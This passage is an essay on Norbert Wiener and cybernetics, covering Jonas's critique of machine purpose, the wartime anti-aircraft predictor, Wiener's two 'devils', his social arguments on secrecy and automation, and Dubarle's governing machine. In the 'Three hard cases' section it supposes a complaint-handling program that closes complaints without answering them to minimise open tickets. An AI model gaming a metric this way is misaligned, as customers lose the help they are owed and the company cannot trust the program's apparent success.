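Hans Jonas (1953), a German-born philosopher, made a different objection in *A Critique of Cybernetics*. He granted that a servomechanism, a machine that corrects itself by feedback, can carry out a purpose, but he denied that it has one. The torpedo carries out the purpose of the people who built and launched it, and nothing in its sensors, its rudder or the connection between them makes sinking the ship matter to it.

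Jonas thought that cybernetics had explained perception and movement but left out the appetite, fear or other concern that joins them in an animal. A dog goes to food it smells because it is hungry, not just because its nose is connected to its legs. He traced this concern to metabolism. An animal has needs because it stops existing unless it keeps taking in material from outside, whereas a machine is still the same machine when it is switched off.

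One possible reply is that Jonas confused where a purpose comes from with who has it. A soldier gets his objective from an officer, but he still has it. Natural selection may have given animals their aims without any intention, yet a dog's hunger is still its own. So the fact that engineers gave the torpedo its goal doesn't settle whether the torpedo has a purpose. But Jonas's argument doesn't depend only on origins. The soldier understands the order and cares about something that bears on it, even if only his own survival, and Jonas claimed that the torpedo does neither.

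Another reply is to build a machine with needs. A robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs low has to act to keep running. Jonas could answer that a flat battery is bad only for the robot's owner. The disagreement is then about whether anything can be good or bad for a machine, which can't be settled by measuring its feedback loops.

Nahas largely agrees with criticism like Jonas's. He argues that a goal must originate in an agent to whom someone can ascribe it, and that the functions of machines depend on the purposes of living agents. Rózsahegyi also holds that nobody can fully explain the content of a machine's goal without mentioning the people who built it. But she keeps a distinction that Jonas's objection tends to hide. A hunting gun and a homing torpedo both serve human purposes, but only the torpedo is directed by its target. The gun works the same way whether or not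 there is an animal in front of it, while the appearance of a target changes the whole working of the torpedo.

It seems best to say that feedback gives a machine a goal in the sense of a state that its behaviour tends to bring about despite disturbances. As Jonas argued, having a goal in this sense doesn't mean that the machine cares about the result. But Rosenblueth and Wiener were right that this weaker sense is often enough to predict what the machine will do.

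### Three hard cases

Jonas's distinction matters even for a thermostat. In the earlier example, a faulty thermometer makes the thermostat hold the house at 17 °C instead of 20 °C. An observer who relied only on behaviour would say that its goal was 17 °C and that it was working perfectly, while the owner would say that it was failing to reach 20 °C. Calling 17 °C a mistake requires a standard apart from the behaviour, and here that standard is a mark on the dial that people put there for their own use.

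A crew might fire a homing torpedo at a ship that does not exist because a sonar operator misread an echo. If the sea is silent, the torpedo receives no signal and has no error to correct. By the 1943 definition, its behaviour is not teleological at that moment, although it would be as soon as a propeller started up. One can still say that the torpedo is built to steer towards sound, just as a thermostat has a setting when the house is already warm, but not that it is looking for that particular ship, which only the crew has in mind.

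If a torpedo that homes on sound hits a noisemaker instead of a ship, it has reached its goal as Rosenblueth and Wiener defined it, but the crew has not reached theirs. A person fooled by a decoy could later discover the mistake. A simple homing torpedo could not, because it has no representation of a ship, apart from the sound, to compare with what it hit.

The last case is a program whose stated goal differs from the one it pursues. Suppose a company installs a program to solve its customers' problems, and the program measures its success by how few complaints remain open. It learns to close complaints without answering them. If a customer reopens a complaint, the program closes it again, but if a complaint stays closed while the problem remains, the program does nothing. By the same tests used for the torpedo, the program's goal is to have no open complaints, whatever goal the company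 documented.

The behaviouristic method is most useful here, because someone who trusted the stated goal would predict the program's behaviour badly. On Jonas's view, solving the problems was the company's purpose, never the program's, and the program does not care about closing the complaints either. He may well be right, but the company still needs to know whether the program will solve the problems or only close the complaints.

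### What makes something an artificial agent

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that an agent must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, criteria that do not mention purposes or feelings. They framed these criteria in terms of systems that change state according to rules, so relating them to Wiener's feedback is an interpretation.

*Interactivity* means that the system and its surroundings can act on each other. A system with feedback is interactive, but so is a vending machine, which takes coins and delivers drinks without correcting any error.

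*Autonomy* means that the system can change its own state without responding directly to something outside it. This is narrower than the everyday sense of acting without supervision. A basic thermostat runs all winter unsupervised, but it switches only in response to the temperature. If it has a clock that lowers the setting at night, it changes state by itself, but this autonomy comes from the clock rather than the feedback.

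*Adaptability* means that the system's interactions can change the rules by which it moves from one state to another. A proportional controller that only corrects the temperature is not adaptable, because its correction changes with each measurement but its rule stays the same. A controller that also recorded how slowly the house warmed up and adjusted its own gain accordingly would be adaptable. That adjustment would be a further feedback loop, in which past results change the rule itself.

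Whether a system meets the criteria depends on what the observer chooses to record, which Floridi and Sanders called the level of abstraction. Someone who counts a turn of the dial as one of the thermostat's interactions could say that even the basic model changes its rule. Floridi and Sanders also discussed a machine made of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. It seems to follow fixed rules in a single game and to change them over a series of games, but someone who can see the whole learning procedure sees that it never changes. Taylor's worry about the observer applies here too, but Floridi and Sanders made dependence on the observer part of the definition.

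Their criteria leave out goals, so a program that rewrote its own rules at random whenever it received a message could meet all three. The working definition of an *artificial agent* excludes that program because the definition requires an agent to choose actions towards a goal. Feedback can supply the goal, in the weaker sense of a state that the system's behaviour tends to bring about. The homing torpedo meets this definition. It is also interactive, and autonomous if it can begin a search pattern by itself, but it is not adaptable, because nothing that happens on the way to the target changes its steering rule.

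## Predicting an opponent who can change course

In the Second World War, an anti-aircraft shell took up to 20 seconds to reach an aircraft. An aircraft flying at 300 miles an hour covers about 2,900 yards in that time, so the gunner had to aim far ahead of it. The shell would miss if the pilot turned after the gun fired.

In September 1940, during the German bombing of Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research, asking for "some corner of activity in which I may be of use" (Peter Galison, *The Ontology of the Enemy*, 1994). He soon settled on the problem of prediction. According to *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, David Mindell's 1996 history of control engineering from 1916 to 1945, a new federal agency, the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), gave him a contract that December. He then hired Bigelow to work with him.

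### The trouble with straight lines

Wiener's final report on the project, *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942), starts with the simplest forecast. The gunner measures the aircraft's position and velocity, multiplies the velocity by the shell's time of flight, and adds the result to the position. This is exact only if the aircraft flies perfectly straight and the instruments make no errors. Even a pilot who tries to fly straight drifts a little, and the people tracking him make errors too. If the aircraft flies at 300 miles an hour and the shell takes 20 seconds to reach it, an error of one degree in the heading moves the forecast by about 51 yards. Wiener assumed that a shell had to burst within about 40 yards to destroy the aircraft, so an error that small could make the shot fail.

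Wiener first tried to design a circuit whose output would match the value its input would have a fixed time later. No real circuit can do this exactly, so he tested approximations on Bush's differential analyzer, a mechanical computer, using tracks made of straight segments. The circuits that predicted well along a straight segment overshot enormously at the corners. Simpler circuits overshot less but barely predicted at all. Designers of feedback loops face a similar conflict when they choose the gain. Wiener concluded that he had to find the best compromise between accuracy and stability, which required a number that measured how bad a forecast was.

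### Choosing the forecast with the least error

The natural measure of a prediction method would have been the number of hits, but Wiener could find no manageable mathematics for it. He instead defined the best method as the one with the smallest mean-square error, which is the average over time of the squared distance between the forecast and actual positions.

Wiener knew that mean-square error had serious faults as a measure. Suppose one predictor always misses by 50 yards, while another is exactly right half the time and misses by 200 yards the other half. Their mean-square errors are 2,500 and 20,000 square yards. The first predictor ranks better, although it never brings a shell within 40 yards of the target and the second does so half the time. Wiener wrote that a shell bursting more than 100 yards away was as useless as one a mile away. The NDRC's staff thought this too strong and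 added a footnote. In one calculation for the British 3.7-inch gun, about a fifth of the damaging rounds burst more than 400 feet (about 133 yards) from the target.

The forecast relied on the statistics of past flight, mainly the *autocorrelation*, which measures how closely a quantity at one moment is related to the same quantity a given time later. Wiener noted that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had worked out an essentially similar method somewhat earlier. Wiener learned of it only when his own work was well under way.

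A simplified example, with invented figures, shows what such a forecast can achieve. An aircraft weaves about a known average course. Its sideways deviation at time t is x(t), which averages zero and has a normal size (standard deviation) of σ. The correlation between the deviation now and the deviation L seconds later is

ρ = exp(−L/T),

where T is large for an aircraft that drifts slowly and small for one that weaves quickly. A linear forecast multiplies the present deviation by some number a. Its mean-square error is

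σ²(1 − 2aρ + a²) = σ²[(a − ρ)² + 1 − ρ²].

The error is smallest when a = ρ, so the best linear forecast is exp(−L/T) times the present deviation, and its typical error is

σ√(1 − exp(−2L/T)).

Earlier positions don't improve the prediction, because with this form of correlation the present deviation already contains all the past information that is relevant to the future. The table gives the typical error as a fraction of σ.

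| Seconds ahead (L) | Slow drift (T = 20 s) | Fast weaving (T = 5 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Suppose that σ is 100 yards, the aircraft is now 100 yards to the right of its average course, and the shell will take 10 seconds to arrive. If T is 20 seconds, the best forecast is 61 yards to the right, with a typical error of 80 yards. If T is 5 seconds, the best forecast is 14 yards to the right, with a typical error of 99 yards. A gunner who ignored the weaving and aimed at the average course would have a typical error of 100 yards, so when the aircraft manoeuvres rapidly, even the best forecast is barely better than ignoring the weaving.

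The difference in hits is smaller still. If the errors follow a bell curve, a gunner who ignores the weaving puts 31 per cent of shots within 40 yards sideways of the aircraft. The forecast raises this to 38 per cent for the slowly drifting aircraft and leaves it at 31 per cent for the other aircraft.

All this assumes that the autocorrelation measured on past flights also holds for the next one. Wiener wrote that whether flight statistics are stable enough is a question of fact, and that every method of prediction depends on the answer.

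### How the predictor performed

Bigelow built a machine that produced imitation flight tracks in the laboratory. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and an operator tried to follow it with a second spot. The operator's control set the second spot's velocity instead of its position, and Bigelow deliberately made the feel of the control misleading. The task was meant to be too hard for the operator, because this kept the statistics of the track steady. A circuit adjusted to the autocorrelation of earlier runs then predicted the track.

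Wiener and Bigelow demonstrated their predictor to NDRC officials in July 1942. George Stibitz of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who supervised the project for the committee, tried the device and recalled that it gave him "the feeling of having my mind read". Warren Weaver, the mathematician in charge of the committee's fire-control research, asked whether it was a useful miracle or a useless one. The demonstration showed that a circuit could anticipate a person's movements. But Bigelow had designed his machine to make the statistics of those movements stable, and nobody yet knew whether the statistics of real flight were stable.

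Weaver's section told Wiener to investigate, so he and Bigelow toured military bases and laboratories. At Camp Davis in North Carolina, the Army gave them the records of two flights, courses 303 and 304. Wiener analysed course 303 second by second and found a gap in its spectrum, the breakdown of the motion into fast and slow components, at a period of about 13.5 seconds. He took the slower components to be the aircraft's own motion and the faster ones to be tracking errors. His forecast combined the aircraft's present position with its positions over the previous 10 seconds to estimate where it would be 20 seconds later.

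When predicting 20 seconds ahead from 10 seconds of past data, Wiener's statistical method did not substantially improve on existing practice or on a memory-point method, which calculates velocity from the present position and one remembered earlier position. Bell Laboratories had a rival design by Hendrik Bode, who had done leading work on feedback amplifiers. Mindell reports that, on recorded flights, Wiener's method was only marginally more effective than Bode's, which was far simpler.

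In an interview by Najafi and Galison (2003), also titled *The Ontology of the Enemy*, Galison says that the predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, and that data from one pilot did not predict another very well. This is roughly what the table would suggest. An aircraft cannot change direction instantly, so its present motion is a much better guide to the next two seconds than to the next twenty.

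The theory also had practical problems. It assumed an infinitely long record of the past, but a gun crew might track an aircraft for only a few seconds before firing. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh later extended the theory to a finite stretch of past data, as *IEEE Systems, Man, & Cybernetics Magazine* (2015) explains, but that was too late for the war. The predictor would also have needed large, complicated electronics.

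By November 1942, Bigelow had concluded that the method had no practical use in fire control at that time, and he doubted that Wiener could bring himself to admit it. The NDRC ended the project in January 1943. Wiener objected that two flights were too few, and that someone ought to compare the methods on ten or a hundred. He was right that two flights could not show which method was better in general. But the committee had to choose equipment to manufacture during a war, and a marginal gain on two flights was a weak case for the more complicated machine.

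Mindell suspects this is not the whole explanation. Wiener's two contracts cost just over $30,000, less than a third of one per cent of what the fire-control divisions spent. Weaver also still thought highly of the theory, and in 1944 he predicted that the theory of smoothing, which separates a signal from noise, would be one of the group's outstanding contributions. Mindell wonders whether Wiener fitted in badly with the committee's members, but he found no documents that confirm it.

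### What the gunners used instead

The system that the Army sent into battle combined three devices. The SCR-584 radar, from the MIT Radiation Laboratory, tracked the target automatically. The M-9 director, an electrical computer from Bell Laboratories, calculated where to aim, and motors turned the guns. The shells carried proximity fuzes, small radio devices that detonated them near the target. These fuzes could not correct a shell's path, but the crew no longer had to set the time of the explosion before firing, as they had with earlier fuzes.

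The system's best results came in 1944 against the V-1, a pilotless German flying bomb. Germany launched almost 7,500 of them at London in 80 days. From 18 June to 17 July, the automated guns shot down 343, or 10 per cent of the attack. From then until the end of August they shot down 1,286, or 34 per cent. Prediction was only part of the reason for the improvement. In mid-July the guns moved from a ring south of London to the coast, where they could fire without endangering British fighters, and engineers from the Radiation Laboratory were there to adjust the radars and train the crews.

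The M-9's calculations were based on a target flying at a constant height, and it worked best when the target also flew straight. According to Mindell, bomber crews quickly learned not to fly that way. The V-1 was small and fast, but its automatic pilot held it on course and could not respond to gunfire, so it kept flying in the way the M-9 was designed to predict.

The NDRC had anticipated this difficulty. The preface to Wiener's report points out that if guns became deadly enough against aircraft flying straight, enemy pilots would stop flying straight. The problem of hitting aircraft in straight flight would then become relatively unimportant.

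### The two devils

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener described two kinds of opponent and named them after an old religious dispute. The followers of Mani, a third-century Persian prophet, believed that an evil power was fighting a good one. Augustine, a former Manichaean, came to believe that evil was only an absence or incompleteness of good.

Wiener's *Augustinian devil* is disorder without intent. A scientist may need all her resources to work out the pattern behind confusing measurements, but once she has done so, the pattern will not change in order to confuse her again. The *Manichaean devil* is an opponent who wants to win. He keeps his policy secret, bluffs, and changes the policy if he sees someone beginning to understand it. Wiener compared him to a poker player. Following John von Neumann's theory of games, he explained that a player bluffs partly to win the hand and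 partly so that the others can never be sure he isn't bluffing.

In a pilot's flight, gusts of wind and tracking errors are Augustinian, while a turn made to escape the shells is Manichaean. Wiener's predictor treated both as parts of one statistical series.

Another invented example shows the danger in this. While the shell is in the air, a pilot can turn left or right, and the gunner must choose which side to aim at. Past records show that pilots turn left 80 per cent of the time. If this is a fixed habit, the gunner should always aim left, and he will choose correctly 80 per cent of the time. The better the records fit past behaviour, the more confident he will be in this choice. But a pilot who notices that the shells always burst on the left will turn right, and the gunner will then be wrong every time.

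The gunner can protect himself by tossing a coin before each shot. He will then be right half the time whatever the pilot does, and the pilot gains nothing by studying him. But this is worse than the 80 per cent the gunner could get against pilots who never change their habits, so he has to decide which kind of opponent he faces before he can say which method is best. The least mean-square criterion cannot help him decide, because it is based on a method's average performance over a series whose statistics stay the same.

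Keeping the records up to date helps only if the opponent changes more slowly than the gunner can measure. It also gives the opponent something new to exploit. A pilot who knew that the predictor relied on his last 10 seconds of flight could drift left for 10 seconds and then turn sharply right. Other intelligent opponents, such as intruders in computer networks, can mislead a predictor in the same way, but they have limits too. An aircraft has inertia, and a bomber has to fly fairly steadily while its crew aims the bombs. These limits make even a cunning pilot predictable over a second or two.

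### Did cybernetics inherit an enemy?

Galison argues that cybernetics cannot be understood apart from the enemy pilot. In his interview with Najafi, he distinguishes three images of the enemy in the Second World War. Allied propaganda often showed the Japanese as less than human. To a bomber crew, the people in a city far below were anonymous. Wiener's enemy was a cold and calculating opponent, so closely joined to his machine that a gunner could not tell them apart. If the aircraft rocked from side to side, the forecast was the same whether the pilot, the aircraft's design or the wind was responsible.

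On Galison's account, Wiener described the enemy pilot by inputs and outputs because he could not question him. He then described the Allied gunner the same way, although he could have questioned him, and went on to apply this picture to human purpose in general. In November 1944, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring gave Wiener a list of 14 mental abilities, and Wiener undertook to reduce each to something measurable from outside. Galison sees a similar process in American city planning. After experts had studied how bombing destroyed German and Japanese cities, planners began to see their own cities as targets and to spread out housing and factories.

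Cultural critics have taken the military reading further. *The Cybernetic Delirium of Norbert Wiener*, an essay that draws on the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, finds a military undertone in Wiener's stated aim to "attack the problems of control and communications in general". This is weak evidence, because mathematicians commonly speak of attacking problems that have nothing to do with war. The essay also credits Wiener and Bigelow's work with significant advances in the anti-aircraft guns used in the war, which is hard to reconcile with the NDRC's decision to drop the predictor.

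Mindell objects that accounts like Galison's centre on Wiener and neglect the engineers around him. Many of them already thought of people as parts of feedback loops. The Sperry company's pre-war gun directors needed operators to keep one dial matched to another. In May 1941, the MIT engineer Harold Hazen wrote to Weaver that the committee should study the human being "as a servo", because the operator affected the whole system's behaviour. Mindell dates Wiener's first mention of a similar idea to the spring of 1942. That May, E. B. Ferrell of Bell Laboratories described a man tracking an aircraft as a negative feedback loop running through his eye, brain and muscles, and explained how bad timing in the loop would make the tracking jerky.

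Mindell concludes that Wiener gave inspired expression to ideas that control engineers already shared, but seldom acknowledged the engineers. *The Human Use of Human Beings* names Leibniz, Pascal, Maxwell and Gibbs as ancestors of cybernetics, but not Hazen or Elmer Sperry. In a review, Thomas Haigh (2003) described Mindell's later book on these earlier engineers as a history of "quintessentially cybernetic concepts" before cybernetics existed.

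This evidence confirms Galison's claim that people came to look like feedback devices in the course of military work, but it weakens his claim that this view came from imagining an unreachable enemy. Hazen and Ferrell were writing about operators on their own side, whom they could watch, question and train. A gun sight that shook when a man turned its handwheel was enough to lead them to describe a person as a feedback device. Galison may still be right about Wiener himself, whose project did begin with the enemy's aircraft.

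*The Cybernetic Apparatus* (Bernard Geoghegan, 2012) places cybernetics among research programmes that the Rockefeller Foundation and other institutions supported. It shows how cybernetics and information theory became an ideal of scientific neutrality and political order in the 1940s and 1950s. Weaver linked these programmes to the war, since he ran both the foundation's natural sciences programme and the committee's fire-control research. According to Mindell, he and the foundation supported Wiener's early work on cybernetics after the war. The same ideas could therefore appeal to someone planning air defence and to someone hoping to make the human sciences more exact. Galison himself grants that cybernetics spread well beyond war, and gives Gregory Bateson as an example of someone who did not use it for weapons.

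Wiener's own account of science also counts against the strongest version of the thesis. He held that the scientist's opponent is the Augustinian devil. He cited Einstein's remark that God is subtle but not malicious, and took it to mean that nature is hard to understand but does not cheat. A physicist can repeat an experiment for years without fearing that nature will change its behaviour in response to her method. Her success therefore depends on her best moments, while a chess player's depends on his worst, because an alert opponent will punish a single mistake.

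Wiener still used the language of conflict, describing this as a game and calling disorganization the scientist's "arch-enemy". But he did not think the enemy pilot was a good model for everything else. He warned that scientists need to expect an honest opponent in the laboratory, but that this habit makes them easy for unprincipled people to deceive in war and politics.

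## What The Human Use of Human Beings argues

*The Human Use of Human Beings*, the source of Wiener's warning that scientists are easy to deceive in politics, is largely about society. Wiener argued that people can understand a society only by studying its messages and its means of sending them. These messages include orders, laws, news and scientific papers, and he expected a growing share of messages to be sent to, from and between machines.

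Wiener argued that the world tends towards disorder, and that living things hold it off for a while by taking in information and acting on it. People can do this better than other animals because they go on learning for so much of their lives. He concluded that a society in which orders only travel downwards makes little use of this ability, so it wastes its people and is less likely to last.

### Order in a world that runs down

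The argument starts with the American physicist Willard Gibbs. In Newton's physics, the past determines the future. But nobody can measure a starting state exactly, so Gibbs considered all the starting states that fit the measurements and asked what would happen in most of them. After Gibbs, physicists no longer claimed to know what would always happen, only what was overwhelmingly likely to happen. Wiener credited Gibbs, ahead of Einstein, Heisenberg and Planck, with the first great revolution of twentieth-century physics.

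In Gibbs's account, entropy rises because disorderly states are more probable than orderly ones. Wiener used a thought experiment of Maxwell's to explain how order can still grow locally. Tiny demons guard two doors in a container of gas. One demon lets only fast molecules through and the other only slow ones, which creates a temperature difference that could drive an engine. The demons seem to get useful energy from information alone.

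Nineteenth-century physicists assumed that Maxwell's demon could get information about gas molecules without using energy. Wiener pointed out that the demon has to see the molecules, so light must strike them and then reach its eye. These collisions gradually bring the light and the gas into equilibrium, until light arrives equally from every direction and the demon can no longer see the molecules. It can continue only if new light comes from outside, as sunlight does on Earth.

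This is a good argument that order needs a continuing supply of energy and information. It doesn't show which kind of society is best, because a dictatorship also takes in food, fuel and reports. To show that, Wiener needed a further argument about what people can do with information.

Wiener used entropy to argue against the American belief in endless progress. For most of history, he wrote, the conditions of life changed slowly, and one of Columbus's sailors would have been a valuable seaman in the American navy of the 1860s. He considered the last four centuries exceptional, partly because Europeans had found new lands to use up. He compared this period to the Mad Hatter's tea party, where the guests move to clean places when they have finished the cakes. The March Hare changes the subject when Alice asks what will happen once they get back to their first seats.

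Wiener called people "shipwrecked passengers on a doomed planet", but he thought human values mattered just as much despite this. Heims thinks the stable patterns later physicists discovered make the picture less bleak. If order arises so readily, maintaining it looks more like cooperation with nature than a heroic fight against it.

### Why people are not ants

Wiener used "learning" to mean feedback that changes a general method, not just a single action. An animal in a maze learns when it gives up a whole plan for getting through and tries another.

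Wiener thought that fascists wanted a society like an ants' nest, where each individual has one job from birth, and that they misunderstood both ants and people. An ant has an external skeleton, so it can grow only by shedding it and forming another. Before adulthood it rebuilds its body so thoroughly that few memories can survive. The adult therefore has to behave almost perfectly from the start, with little room for trial and error.

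Breathing limits an insect's size as well. Air diffuses to its tissues through fine tubes, and the time this takes increases with the square of the distance, so oxygen takes nine times as long to travel three times as far. Wiener compared an insect to a cottage, which gets enough air through the gaps around its windows, and a large animal to a skyscraper, which needs fans. An insect's small body also limits its nervous system. Its nerve cells are not much smaller than a person's, so it has room for far fewer of them.

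People develop in the opposite way. A mouse lives for about three years and can breed at three months, a twelfth of the way through its life. People reach puberty after about a fifth of theirs, and someone who studies until 30 may spend 40 per cent of a normal life learning. Wiener concluded that a society based on learning is as natural for people as one based on inherited behaviour is for ants.

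The biology explains why ants can't live like people, but it doesn't show that organizing people like ants would be wrong. Wiener admitted that someone could do this, but he objected that it would degrade people and waste their abilities.

Gibbs matters to the argument about waste. If nobody can know which jobs will be necessary in 30 years, a society needs people who can learn new ones, even though people trained for one job from birth might do it very well as long as it stayed necessary. Wiener wrote that permanent, fixed functions would reduce humanity's chances of a reasonably long existence on Earth. The charge of degradation depends on the moral belief that people ought to be able to use their abilities, which Wiener held but did not prove. It doesn't follow from biology or physics.

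### What "inhuman use" means

In a first-edition passage that Heims quotes, Wiener described organizations in which all orders come from above and none return. He called this "an ideal held by many Fascists, Strong Men in Business, and Government", and said the book was a protest against "this inhuman use of human beings". He considered any use of a person inhuman if it demanded less of him, or credited him with less, than his full status as a human being. He gave the example of chaining someone to an oar, and thought that giving him a purely repetitive factory job was nearly as bad.

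The second edition has milder examples. One is a businessman who surrounds himself with yes-men. Another is the head of a large laboratory who gives each scientist a single problem and resents it when they think about anything wider. Wiener thought that such people preferred an order more rigid than the democracy they praised in public.

One-way orders also harm the people who give them. The control rooms of the Panama Canal have telltales like the railway's, and without them a lock master might send a battleship into a closed gate. In the American Revolution, officials in England carelessly failed to send orders that would have brought two British armies together at Saratoga, and General Burgoyne's army was disastrously defeated. Wiener thought a proper system of two-way communication would have prevented the defeat.

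His measure of information can show what yes-men cost, though the following example is invented. Suppose a factory has a serious problem in one week out of eight, and the foreman makes a report every week. If he always tells the truth, the average report carries

−(1/8) log₂(1/8) − (7/8) log₂(7/8) ≈ 0.54 bits.

If he reports that all is well whatever happens, his reports carry no information. If he hides half the problems at random, they carry about 0.21 bits. Hiding them removes about three-fifths of the information, because the owner also can no longer trust a report that all is well.

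But a ruler can receive plenty of information and still treat people badly. A secret police force that reports every complaint gives a dictator excellent feedback, which he can use to arrest the people who complained. So messages from the people need to be able to change the ruler's goals, not just help him achieve them. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker interprets Wiener in this stronger way, as saying that a society is healthy if information from its members affects how it is governed, and unhealthy if dogma and authority impose control from the top.

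### The two editions

In the first edition, published in 1950, Wiener aimed to explain what machines could do in fields that had belonged to people, and to warn against exploiting those abilities selfishly. In the preface to the 1954 edition, he instead described the subject as the effect of Gibbs's point of view on modern life. He left several chapters essentially the same and added material he had learned of since 1950, including the work of Ross Ashby.

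The largest cuts that Heims describes came in the chapter on progress and entropy. In the first edition, Wiener gave a more detailed history of inventions. He discussed America's dependence on other countries for oil, copper and tin, and a possible energy crisis if nobody found new sources. He also reviewed progress in medicine and warned that synthetic foods might contain tiny amounts of substances that cause cancer.

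Most of the attack on American politics at the end of the book was also cut. In 1950, Wiener had compared the FBI to the Soviet secret police and called congressional investigations and loyalty oaths for teachers a new inquisition. He accused the country's leaders of copying Communist methods without any belief that could make them tolerable. He condemned the Communists' ruthlessness but respected their insistence on the dignity and rights of workers.

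Heims connects the change to the political climate of 1954, when the government held hearings on whether J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the building of the atomic bomb, was a security risk. He finds it unsurprising that a publisher would then prefer a different focus, and notes that Wiener was busy with a lecture tour of India and other work. His explanation is plausible, but he offers no record of who asked for which cuts, and he assumes that Wiener must have agreed to them.

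In the new edition's chapter on secrecy, Wiener criticized Senator McCarthy by name and described the arms race as a "vast apocalyptic spiral". The physics also adds a practical reason for keeping a society open, which is that the future is uncertain. But it can make a moral protest look like a result in physics. The 1950 edition was clearer that Wiener was taking a side.

### Secrecy

The chapter on secrecy opens with Wiener's complaint that Americans treated information like gold, as something to buy, sell and store. Gold suits this treatment because it keeps its value as it changes hands, and two identical bars are worth twice as much as one. But two copies of a 3-bit message carry only 3 bits between them, and information loses value as other people learn it or as conditions change.

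He therefore thought that a country could not protect itself for long by filling its libraries with secret reports, and wrote that there was "no Maginot Line of the brain", after the French fortifications that failed to stop the German invasion of 1940. He thought that security came from continuing to learn, and that it was much more important, and much harder, for a country to have adequate knowledge than to keep that knowledge from an enemy.

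Wiener's best evidence came from his own war work, where a type of equation he had helped to solve turned up in three military projects, each with its own level of secrecy. The people on one project could not learn what the others had done, so the work took the equivalent of three independent discoveries. Wiener estimated the delay at six months to a year, and probably considerably more. An enemy who stole the work would have had to make very good use of it to do as much harm as the delay did.

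Wiener accepted some secrecy. Orders to a small unit in battle go out of date in an hour or two, so it hardly matters if the enemy can decode them in three hours, but the receiving officer must be able to read them in about two minutes. The plan for a whole campaign needs a stronger cipher because it stays useful for longer. A law of nature can't be kept secret this way because scientists elsewhere can discover it themselves. Wiener argued that the only secret of the atomic bomb worth keeping had been that it was possible. He reckoned that scientists are about halfway to solving a problem once they know it has an answer.

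Wiener predicted that other countries would need only a few years to build the bomb, and by the time of the second edition the Soviet Union had tested one. Soviet spies had obtained some of the American research, which makes the example less clear. But his main claim still holds if secrecy delays other countries while slowing down a country's own scientists. How worthwhile the delay is depends on the secret. In 1947 Wiener had refused to send a wartime paper to a missile engineer, so he did not believe that scientists should share everything with everyone.

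### The second industrial revolution

In Wiener's account, the first industrial revolution replaced human and animal muscle. Steam engines pumped water out of mines, work slaves had sometimes done, and he regarded this as a great humanitarian advance. In the textile industry, however, steam engines helped make workers' lives worse.

He thought some of this harm came from a technical detail. A loom needs little power, but a large steam engine was much cheaper to run than several small ones. Only rotating shafts and belts could carry its power, so owners had to put many looms in one building near the engine, and the workers had to move there. Small electric motors later removed this need. If they had existed from the beginning, Wiener thought, much spinning and weaving could have stayed in people's homes. He did not claim that machinery explained everything, since some owners had built factories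 earlier to discipline their workers.

The vacuum tube began the second revolution. In older machines, the parts that controlled a process often had to carry a good deal of the power themselves. A vacuum tube allowed a weak electrical signal to control a strong current. Engineers could work out the pattern of control in a small, cheap circuit and amplify the result enough to move something as heavy as a steel-rolling mill. The same kind of circuit could control many different machines, so engineers no longer needed to invent a new mechanism for each one.

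By 1940, Wiener was convinced that automatic factories were coming, and he told Vannevar Bush so. A computer would direct the work through the artificial senses and muscles he described in *Cybernetics*. Terrell Bynum writes in *Norbert Wiener’s Vision* that Wiener also expected the computer to take over the simpler judgements of clerks, accountants and factory librarians. In 1948, Wiener wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and that the new one was bound to devalue the human brain.

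Wiener called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour, and argued that anyone who competed with it would have to accept a slave's conditions. He expected it to cause unemployment worse than that of the 1930s. He thought the new machines would take 10 to 20 years to come into general use, unless a war sped up the process.

### What happened to work

Unemployment on that scale did not follow. According to official American figures, about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed in 1933. Between 1950 and 1970, the annual rate never reached 7 per cent, and it was below 4 per cent at the end of the 1960s. It was still under 10 per cent in 1982, the worst year of the following half-century.

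Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves best fits a worker who must keep doing the same job as the machine. But if a machine makes screws more cheaply, people may buy more screws or spend the savings on something else, which other workers have to provide. Somebody also has to build and repair the machine. Wiener's own history includes an example of new demand, in which steamboats on the Mississippi opened up the interior of the United States.

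Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment was wrong, at least for the period in which he expected it to come true. One defence is that he was giving a warning, and people took it. Bynum reports that Wiener met union leaders, managers and public officials to discuss rules that could limit the harm. But in 1948 Wiener had written that the answer was a society based on values other than buying and selling, and mass unemployment didn't arrive even though the United States never became such a society.

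Wiener also feared harms that the unemployment rate does not measure. Heims cites the historian David Noble, who documented how automation in the machine-tool industry took the skill out of machinists' jobs. A machinist who used to plan a difficult cut and now watches a machine make it is still employed, but by Wiener's definition his employer is making a more inhuman use of him than before.

Recent evidence on young workers is closer to what Wiener predicted about the brain. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their first study, in 2025, used payroll records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The title of the 2026 update begins "No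 Widespread Displacement".

The 19 per cent gap compares these young people's employment in the exposed jobs with employment elsewhere, so it doesn't show how many of them lost their jobs. Employment in the exposed jobs could have fallen from 100 to 81 while employment elsewhere stayed at 100, or it could have stayed at 100 while employment elsewhere rose to about 123. Employers can also produce such a gap by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone. The figures give some support to the idea that machines are reducing demand for beginners' mental work, but they don't support a forecast of general unemployment.

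### A machine for governing

In December 1948, a French Dominican friar named Dominique Dubarle reviewed *Cybernetics* in the newspaper *Le Monde*. He imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or machine for governing, that would collect information about production and markets, combine it with what was known of average human psychology, and calculate the most probable course of events. Dubarle compared government to a game with incomplete rules and many players. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every part of the game. He feared that such a state could become more powerful than any in history.

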